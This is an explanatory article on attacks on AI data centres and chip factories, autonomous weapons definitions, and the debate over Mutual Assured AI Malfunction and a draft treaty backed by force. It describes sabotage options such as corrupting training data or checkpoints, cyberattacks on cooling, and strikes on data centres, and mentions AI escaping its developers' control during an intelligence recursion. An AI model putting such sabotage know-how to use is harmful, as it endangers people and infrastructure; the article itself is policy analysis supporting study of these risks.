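# Physical attacks on AI data centres and chip factories, and autonomous weapons, as risks in conflict

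## The buildings, factories and weapons in question

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on factories that make its chips and on data centres, which are buildings full of computers with their own power and cooling. Both are large, costly and easy to find, and military and security analysts have begun to treat attacks on them as a risk in conflict. A second risk comes from autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The two subjects overlapped in 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres.

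### From chip factory to data centre

A company building a new AI model needs tens of thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Each chip has three main parts, which the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks separately. Logic does the computing, and high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory layers, supplies it with data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic and does the packaging for the leading American chip designers, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

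A chip factory, or fab, uses light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. It shipped 48 of them in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. A leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars. Its engineers also need the know-how to tune the process until enough of the chips on each wafer work, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), and few companies have managed this.

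The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. Lithography for the most advanced chips also scores 10,000. Advanced packaging, about 90% of which is done by TSMC, scores 8,100, equivalent to 1.2 firms. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 (2.4 firms), and cloud computing, which means renting out data-centre capacity, scores 1,410 (about seven firms).

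The index counts companies, though, so a firm with ten plants on three continents scores the same as a firm with one. The number of sites matters more for physical attacks, which hit individual buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs necessary for AI chips below 20, with the most advanced ones mostly in Taiwan.

The supply chain has more slack in logic chips than in packaging or memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 and 2025 the four leading US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity. Phones and PCs took much of the rest, and in a shortage the designers could outbid the phone makers for it. The designers had no such reserve in packaging, where they took 80–85% of TSMC's main line even after it expanded, or in memory, where by late 2025 they used nearly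 everything the three suppliers could make.

Akimitsu distinguishes between a mineral becoming more expensive and becoming unavailable, and the same distinction applies to bombed factories. A small rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium, almost all of which China produces, made up 1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price would add 0.1% to the chip's cost. But a manufacturer that cannot get the gallium cannot make the chip at any price. An attack on a factory also removes supply, so paying more helps buyers only if someone else has stock or spare capacity.

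Contract manufacturers then build the finished chips into servers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, citing Nvidia's filings. The servers go to data centres, where power and cooling become the scarce inputs. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) explains that AI servers draw far more electricity than older ones and give off so much heat that they need liquid cooling, and that many existing data centres would need major upgrades to house them. A company that loses an AI hall therefore can't simply move the work to an ordinary server room nearby.

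Power is the slowest of these inputs to add. In the United States a typical new generator waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, and Akimitsu cites four to eight years for new transmission lines. Developers build where they can get electricity, cooling and good fibre-optic links together, which rules out many places. They also build on a large scale. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, gives a historical average of about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres) per data centre. The original plan for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates covered ten square miles, though that project is reportedly under review.

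### Training, running and checkpoints

The chips in a data centre do two jobs, training AI models and running them. In training, thousands of chips process enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so a large training run usually takes place in one building or a few closely linked ones. Running a model, which engineers call "inference", means using the finished parameters to answer requests. Each request needs only a small group of chips, and a company can put copies of the model in many data centres and send each request to whichever has room.

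A cloud data centre mostly hosts websites, payment systems, company files and email rather than serving either purpose. Some newer sites exist only for AI, and many do both kinds of work, as did two of the Yandex sites in Russia that Ukrainian drones hit in October 2026. A strike on a mixed site stops both bank payments and AI research, so the damage alone doesn't show which the attacker meant to stop.

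The amount of training work a strike destroys depends on checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Chips fail often in large runs, so the training software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, and engineers restart from the latest one after a failure. If the software saves every *T* hours, a failure at a random moment destroys *T*/2 hours of work on average.

A model's files are small compared with the machinery that produces them. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The extra data needed to resume training can multiply that several times, but the total still fits on a handful of drives and costs little to copy to another city.

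If missiles hit a data centre on day 60 of a 90-day training run, the company loses all sixty days of computation if it kept every checkpoint in that building, but at most a day if it sent a copy elsewhere each night. With a copy, it still needs somewhere to do the remaining thirty days. A company with a second site of similar size can resume once it has freed the chips there from other work. Otherwise it has to rent capacity or wait for new chips and a new data hall, and the delay could run to months or years. A strike on a well-run project therefore mainly destroys computing capacity and leaves the completed work more or less intact. To erase that work as well, an attacker would need a hacker or an insider to reach the copies.

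Ordinary cloud data gives some evidence on this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Amazon said in September 2026 that it could not restore data customers had kept only at two of its damaged Gulf facilities, but that most customers had resumed operations in other regions using backups or data they could still reach. AI developers have strong reasons to keep copies of their models elsewhere, but also a reason to limit the number, since a spy could steal any of them.

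A finished model is even harder to destroy, because copies of it are already stored at every site where it runs. If one site were struck, its users would notice slower service or an outage until the operator moved their traffic to another site.

### Degrees of autonomy in weapons

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that no international forum has agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Two definitions dominate the discussion. Directive 3000.09 from the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. This wording is from the January 2023 text, which President Trump ordered rewritten in June 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same core definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International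 Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that the weapon's sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or some other signal, and the weapon applies force when the signal matches a general "target profile". The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance exactly what, when or where it will strike.

Neither definition requires AI. A landmine, for example, meets the Red Cross definition. Classification depends on who or what selects the target, not on how advanced the weapon is.

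Below full autonomy, the directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which may track targets, suggest them to an operator and steer themselves in the final seconds, but engage only targets that an operator has selected. Within the autonomous category, the directive distinguishes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop in time to prevent unacceptable damage. Some common weapons fall on this scale as follows.

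| Weapon | What selects the target | DoD category | ICRC definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot, during the flight | Remotely operated platform, not autonomous | Outside |
| Drone flying to fixed coordinates | The planner, before launch | Semi-autonomous | Outside: only the navigation is automatic |
| Drone homing by image recognition on a target an operator marked | The operator, before the final approach | Semi-autonomous | Outside: it locks on to a pre-defined target |
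| The same drone, searching an area for anything that matches a profile | Software on the drone | Autonomous | Inside |
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode | Software on the gun, under a crew's watch | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Inside |

Image recognition takes up two rows because the same hardware can do both jobs. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could continue to those targets if they lost the radio link. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by the law and national security outlet Just Security, uses both cases to argue that a weapon's category depends partly on orders and procedure. Its clearest example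 is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself, but its users have had a person approve each attack. Someone watching from the ground or examining the wreckage might be unable to tell which mode a drone was in.

Even on paper, the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is sometimes unclear. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against such a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, the directive doesn't make clear whether a person selected those targets.

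Automatic air-defence guns are the least disputed of the weapons that meet both definitions. They fire at incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. They are usually used where there are no civilians, with an operator able to intervene. The directive exempts them from its senior review when they defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects. Most of the argument over autonomous weapons concerns those in the fourth row of the table, especially weapons that search for people.

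### Four kinds of attacker

Security specialists start from a threat model, a description of who might attack what, how, why, and with what result. Without one, nobody can usefully say whether data centres are vulnerable, because a fence and a guard may stop an arsonist but not a ballistic missile. Four attackers come up repeatedly in the debate about AI, and arguments that hold for one often fail for another.

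A state at war has drones and missiles and little need to hide that it carried out an attack. It may want to hurt an enemy's economy, cut off a military user or retaliate, and its reasons may have nothing to do with AI. Martin describes Ukraine's strikes on Yandex as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, and expects them to have minimal effect on the global AI race.

A rival state in peacetime fears what the other side's next AI model will make possible and wants to slow its development, preferably without starting a war. Clancy and Naugle model a contest in which each country tries to expand its own supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, and may try to degrade the other's. A state could use drones to do this, but it could also use cyberattacks, economic pressure or diplomacy, and a government that wants deniability will probably consider those first.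 The model is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate how likely a state is to use any of these options.

The third attacker, a state enforcing a treaty, is so far hypothetical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty against building AI far beyond human ability, and suggests monitoring memory production, logic fabrication, packaging and server assembly, because so few companies do each. An enforcer would attack a particular site because it believed someone there had broken the rules. Its case for attacking would depend on how well it could detect violations, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that governments could build secret data centres or spread a training run over many sites. It favours tracking the chips from the factory onwards.

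The last type of attacker is a saboteur who doesn't work for a state, such as a militant group, an extortionist, a lone extremist or an employee with a grudge. These attackers lack missiles, but they can set fires, cut cables or shoot at a transformer, and an insider can tamper with equipment that a drone could not single out. One of them could plausibly close a site for a time, but stopping a national AI programme with dozens of sites looks well beyond them, unless an insider can get at the saved model checkpoints.

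### Where the two subjects meet

Drones are one link between attacks on data centres and autonomous weapons. Armed forces used drones against data centres in 2026, but that alone does not make the strikes a case of autonomous weapons. Because a building does not move, a drone can hit it by following fixed coordinates, and such a drone belongs in the second row of the table. Greater autonomy would help an attacker mainly where jamming defeats satellite navigation and the drone has to recognise the building by sight. It may help the defender more, since an automatic gun is one of the few defences that can react to many drones arriving together.

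The other link is the military's reliance on data centres to run AI. Under the June 2026 memorandum that ordered the directive's rewrite, US national security agencies must also adapt the best commercial AI for their missions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Pentagon had already adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and it took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The largest commercial models need racks of AI chips, so a headquarters that uses one to sift intelligence or plan strikes depends on a data centre. Clancy and Naugle compare this to air power's dependence on airfields, which are also fixed places an enemy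 can target.

This dependence has limits. A drone like the V2U carries its own processor and reportedly works without a radio link, so it would keep flying even if every data centre in its country were destroyed. The loss would affect its makers later, when they needed compute to train the next version of its software.

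## The view that threatened sabotage restrains an AI race

A state may want to attack a rival's AI project in peacetime, before the project succeeds, and some strategists think the threat of such an attack could restrain an AI race. The best-known version of this view is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI, which prepares training data. They argue that the great powers can already wreck each other's AI projects, and that once all of them know this, none will risk a dash for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

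### From superintelligence to a standoff

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If only one country had it, that country could invent weapons faster than any other, so its advantage wouldn't depend on any single weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage, the higher of which they call a "strategic monopoly". At the lower level, the country could overpower its rivals, for example with a cyberattack that destroyed their infrastructure all at once, but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from the worst outcomes. At the higher level, it could make those nuclear weapons useless too, by tracking submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down every missile fired in return.

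The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so it isn't obvious how either could get that far ahead. The proposed mechanism is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Multiplying those figures gives the equivalent of a million people, but they assume only a tenfold speed-up overall, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. If two countries were level and one began a recursion six months before the other, it would gain five years of progress while its rival gained half a year. The rival would then begin its own recursion four and a half years behind.

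Nobody knows whether a lead like that would defeat a nuclear power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and other analysts' view that spies would soon copy any breakthrough. They add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack. This matters for MAIM, which depends on leaders believing that a rival might achieve dominance, whether or not it could.

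A rival would also have reason to worry if the leading country lost control of its AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is the likely result of a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk. The argument therefore applies whether a rival expects the leading country to keep control of its AI or lose it, since the rival has reason to fear both outcomes.

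The next step in the argument is that rivals won't wait for either outcome. The leading country could promise to use its AI peacefully, but nobody could hold it to the promise afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that people contemplate preventive attacks when a rival is about to gain a terrible weapon, but they are poor evidence that states carry them out, because in both cases the United States held back and the rival got its weapons.

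If rivals are willing to act and AI projects are easy to disable, a state that starts a bid for dominance should expect it to fail, because a single alarmed rival could stop it. Suppose four rivals each have a 30% chance of sabotaging the project and decide independently. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Hendrycks and colleagues make this case against a 2024 proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. They argue that the site would be visible to satellites and that China would not wait for the result.

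### The ladder of attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a list that runs from the mildest to the most violent.

| Rung | Examples | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones, watching their facilities | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, corrupting its parameters or training data, making chips fail more often, using insiders to tamper with chip factories | Disappointing results that could be bad luck |
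| Overt cyberattack | Shutting down cooling or power, deleting code | An obvious attack, possibly by an unknown party |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or the power plant that feeds it | Destroyed buildings |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | A conflict that has spread beyond AI |

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will rely mostly on the least escalatory steps, espionage and covert sabotage. Espionage comes first because a saboteur needs to know what to hit. According to the paper, a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the office chat program Slack would be enough to get into most companies. Covert sabotage is hard to spot because large training runs give somewhat different results each time even when nobody interferes, and engineers may blame a bug if a new model turns out mediocre. The paper's example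 of this kind of attack is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

Covert tampering with a training run can also ruin backups that a missile usually can't reach, because it corrupts every checkpoint saved after it begins, including copies stored in other cities. If tampering begins on day 20 of a 90-day run and the engineers discover it on day 80, they have to go back to the day-20 checkpoint and lose 60 days of work. If they never discover it, they finish the run with a damaged model and don't know why. An attacker who wants to slow a rival without starting a war would probably prefer tampering to an air raid.

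Hendrycks and colleagues say that if milder measures fail, some leaders may contemplate strikes on data centres, but they call such strikes "likely unnecessary". They also deny advocating attacks on anyone's AI facilities, and compare themselves to the Cold War analysts who described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. Their denial is fair with regard to actual attacks, but they do recommend that states build up the means to attack. They want governments to expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects, and suggest measuring progress by the number of undiscovered software flaws that could cripple a major project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's advocacy arm, calls the paper "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* and urges policymakers to carry it out.

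### Why they think defence fails

If a country could protect its AI project, the threat of sabotage would no longer deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it can't do so without unacceptable delay and expense. No current defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre while flying at more than five times the speed of sound. A country could bury the data centre instead, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would also have to remove the heat of the world's largest supercomputer from underground, and they could hardly enlarge the cavern if the next model needed ten times as many chips.

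Burying a data centre wouldn't stop a hacker or a disloyal employee, and saboteurs could interfere during the several years of construction. Or a rival could threaten something else the country values.

The construction estimates are given without a source. The conclusion depends less on the exact figures than on the assumption that the builder is in a hurry, since a country racing for a lead of a few months can't spend extra years digging. A country that expected superintelligence to take fifteen years might accept the delay. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax" and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

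Threatened sabotage can restrain a race only while AI projects are secure enough to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous models but not secure enough to keep out great powers, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protection against well-financed terrorist groups but do not recommend protection against the most capable states. A company that fears Chinese spies has good reason to go further. If AI projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, rivals could threaten only missile attacks, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, call a dangerously unstable situation. They are otherwise sympathetic to deterrence, because mutual threats slow both sides down, whereas a race makes each side speed up its own work.

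### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to need deliberate maintenance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences against each other's missiles. A side that could shoot down a retaliatory attack might have felt free to strike first, so both agreed to stay vulnerable. The equivalent for AI would be an understanding that nobody fortifies giant data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a rumour of a bunker could convince a rival that it would soon lose its chance to act.

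They also want states to declare their escalation ladders in advance, so that a government whose cooling system is hacked can recognise a limited warning and not mistake it for the start of a war. Each side's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with their reliance on cyberattacks, because a government that proves it has found a flaw in a rival's software also helps the rival to fix it. A state can announce that it would act, but it can't easily display its means of cyberattack the way it can parade missiles.

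*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This would narrow developers' already limited choice of sites. A strike could also still harm people in cities who depend on the computers, for example if the site handled hospital records or payments as well as AI training.

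For this reason the authors want a way to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and a country that admitted inspectors would gain some assurance that its everyday data centres were safe from attack. The authors cite the precedent of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. They also suggest that an AI system could examine a company's code on the premises and report only whether the site was creating a forbidden model. The owner could wipe the AI afterwards, whereas a human inspector would inevitably learn trade secrets. Among their more cooperative proposals are joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together.

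Hendrycks and colleagues see inspection as a step towards cooperation and don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that countries growing rich from ordinary AI will come to trust each other enough for a slow recursion under international supervision, with an agreed division of the benefits.

### How the argument changed

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered the criticisms made over the spring and summer. Their largest change was to loosen the comparison with nuclear weapons. The policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that nuclear deterrence works because retaliation is certain and everyone knows who attacked, and that neither is true of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM doesn't require either condition. They argued that a state sabotages a rival's AI project because it fears the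 project, without waiting to be attacked, and that the sabotage can ruin a training run even if nobody learns who did it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

This answers the objection, but it also means that under MAIM a state may have to carry out real attacks from time to time to keep other states convinced of its threat. Nuclear deterrence is different because it has failed if anyone fires a nuclear weapon.

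Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and colleagues raised a harder problem. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a government values dominance at *V*, rivals have a chance *q* of disabling its project, and sabotage would make it lose *C* on top of the project itself. Giving up is worth zero and racing is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qC*, so threats deter the government only if *qC* is greater than (1 − *q*)*V*. With a 90% chance of sabotage, *C* has to exceed one-ninth of *V*. If *C* is close to zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is virtually certain.

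Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that *C* is large. A racing government would have to spend heavily on protection even if no attack came, and its rivals would step up their interference as the race continued. Hendrycks and Khoja would also tie the worst threats to the most dangerous methods, above all a recursion, so that a government could avoid sabotage by choosing safer ones. A government that raced would therefore be risking a profitable AI industry that nobody would otherwise attack. This is a reasonable answer for a country with a lot of ordinary AI business to lose, but it works less well for a government that thinks its rival is about to achieve dominance, since that government may expect to lose everything anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would race regardless of the response they describe, but this is a judgement about how leaders behave, and no state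 has yet tested it.

Other critics asked what point in AI development would be the red line that triggered sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja chose fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had warned that a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years, and that states with good inspections could agree on an earlier line. But AI research may become autonomous gradually, in which case there might be no particular day on which a country crossed the line. By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of this shift were arguably visible, given how much AI engineering depended on AI coding agents.

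Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence that a vague threat deters attacks, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

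They accept that a state with bad intelligence might attack too early, but attribute that danger to the race for superintelligence, which would exist even without their proposals. They also say that a bid for dominance through AI could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They put more weight on cooperation than the original paper did, describing threats, escalation ladders and inspections as the "scaffolding" for agreements that states could enforce.

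Rendall and colleagues emphasise safety work and not starting a race. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to start. If they are right, Washington could remove much of the danger that MAIM is meant to contain if it held back.

### Force behind a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause on AI development because each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. Researchers at MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, also think a treaty needs force behind it, and conclude that governments should include provisions for using force in the treaty.

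Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, brought the idea to a wide public in TIME magazine, just after an open letter had called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) asked for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. Yudkowsky proposed that states track every AI chip sold and keep lowering the limit on training as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed members to declare that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

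Yudkowsky goes this far because he believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction, whoever built it. He and his colleague Nate Soares argue this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, think a government might gamble on building superintelligence to gain dominance. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no government could gain dominance that way. A government that understood this would stop without being threatened, and force would be needed for those that didn't believe it.

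In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) compared an AI treaty to tax law. The state will eventually use force against someone who refuses to pay, but everyone knows the rule, so nearly everyone pays and nobody gets hurt. He wants the force behind an AI treaty to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". His example is North Korea, with about 50 nuclear weapons, building an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips. He says the great powers should tell it plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. He doubts that North Korea would answer with a nuclear attack, but he would accept the risk. He favours blunt language because he thinks some wars began when a government misread a polite warning, possibly including Hitler's invasion of Poland in 1939 and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait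 in 1990.

He rejects violence by individuals, partly because it would achieve nothing. If someone wrecked one company, its competitors would buy the chips it would have bought, and the research would go on. A ban works only if it applies everywhere, which only states can ensure.

The institute's technical governance team, which includes Abecassis, turned the idea into a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put runs above 10²² under supervision. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored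 site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If one member suspects another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The treaty's executive council, at first just the United States and China, can order an inspection, and the host country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. If that fails, the council can demand the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware.

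The conditions for a Protective Action are stricter than anything in the MAIM ladder. There must be credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the members must first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not take territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression, and the council reviews it afterwards.

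Suppose satellites show a country finishing an undeclared data centre with 50,000 AI chips. Under MAIM, the building breaks no rule. Rivals have to find out what the chips are for, decide whether that threatens them, and choose how far to escalate. The owner may sincerely regard an attack as unprovoked and retaliate. Under the draft treaty, the chips are a violation whatever their purpose, and if the owner is a member, it has agreed in advance to the inspection and the possible strike. The treaty also binds the countries that enforce it, so the United States and China would have to stop their own large training runs, whereas under MAIM each could go on building until a rival became alarmed enough to act.

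In practice the two could turn out more alike than this suggests. The council needs consensus to order an inspection, so either of its two founding members could block one on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, and the draft lets any member take Protective Action without the council's prior approval. One great power would then be deciding alone whether to attack another, as it would under MAIM.

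The draft also allows force against countries that never joined. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its AI chips and its equipment for making them, and it can still be attacked afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence. The drafters say this goes beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. Yudkowsky's comparison with tax law is weaker for countries that never joined. North Korea would know the rule and could avoid a strike by obeying it, but it would have had no part in making it, and might see little difference between a coalition enforcing a treaty and a group of rivals keeping it down.

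Barnett and Scher, two of the four drafters, had earlier compared several possible futures for AI. They rated the risk of war as high in a world of threatened sabotage and low under an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgement, and the low rating depends on the assumption that the United States and China have already agreed to a halt. The drafters concede that neither country currently has the political will to do so. They suggest that credible promises of non-aggression and sharing the benefits of AI might help turn a standoff into an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for much the same transition. The drafters also mention an alternative in which each country's chips contain a switch that the other could use to disable them permanently, which is similar to the joint off-switches in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

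Both plans work only if dangerous AI requires large, visible concentrations of chips. The drafters cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 of the same chips in five years, few enough to hide in an ordinary office building. The drafters would therefore ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips, as well as large training runs. They would check compliance mainly through interviews, informers and intelligence work, because airstrikes can do little to stop researchers from using ideas they already share.

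## The view that threatened sabotage makes war more likely

Many of MAIM's critics accept that a frightened government might attack a rival's AI project, but they disagree with its proponents about what happens once governments build a policy on that threat. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was one of the earliest critiques, written for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later repeated its main warning that neither side would know when the other had become dangerous. Each would therefore watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

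### No clear line to cross

A threat deters only if the other side knows roughly what would trigger it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three of them concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to see it cross and to explain beforehand where the line is. The other four conditions are that the rivals can carry out the threat, that they are willing to, that the threatened harm outweighs the gain, and that the target's leaders weigh harm against gain at all.

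The MAIM proposal would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research. Abecassis thinks the line could hardly be drawn any later, because permitted work, such as AI that writes software by itself, might soon lead to a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A country can also approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. For example, no foreign government would bomb a laboratory because the share of its research done by AI rose from 60% in spring to 65% in summer.

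An earlier line would also cover ordinary commercial products, because a company that trains a better programming model has probably also trained a better AI researcher, whether it meant to or not. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after training by giving it tools and better instructions, so a model could pass an inspection and be over the line three months later without a new training run.

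Mazarr doubts that there is any single threshold. He expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", early in some fields and late in others. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that it would take a large gap between American and Chinese AI to disempower China, and that an American lead of a week would not be enough. If so, how dangerous a project is to a rival depends partly on the rival's own progress. A country that fell behind could find a data centre intolerable that it had tolerated a year earlier.

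Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line has to be exact. They point out that law works with vague words such as "reasonable", and that regular talks between governments could make a vague line clearer. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from an early, mild attack that it had gone too far. This answers the objection that a line must be precise, but the comparison with law is weak, because a court eventually decides what was reasonable and no court can do that for the United States and China. A mild attack is also a poor signal if it is covert, since the victim may blame a software bug. Abecassis would rather put the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can see. He accepts that this would also stop a lot of harmless AI.

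### The observability problem

Even a well-chosen threshold for sabotage is useless if states can't tell who has crossed it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes two possible errors. In a false positive, American spies see China stockpiling AI chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. In a false negative, they miss a new model design that gives China a large lead.

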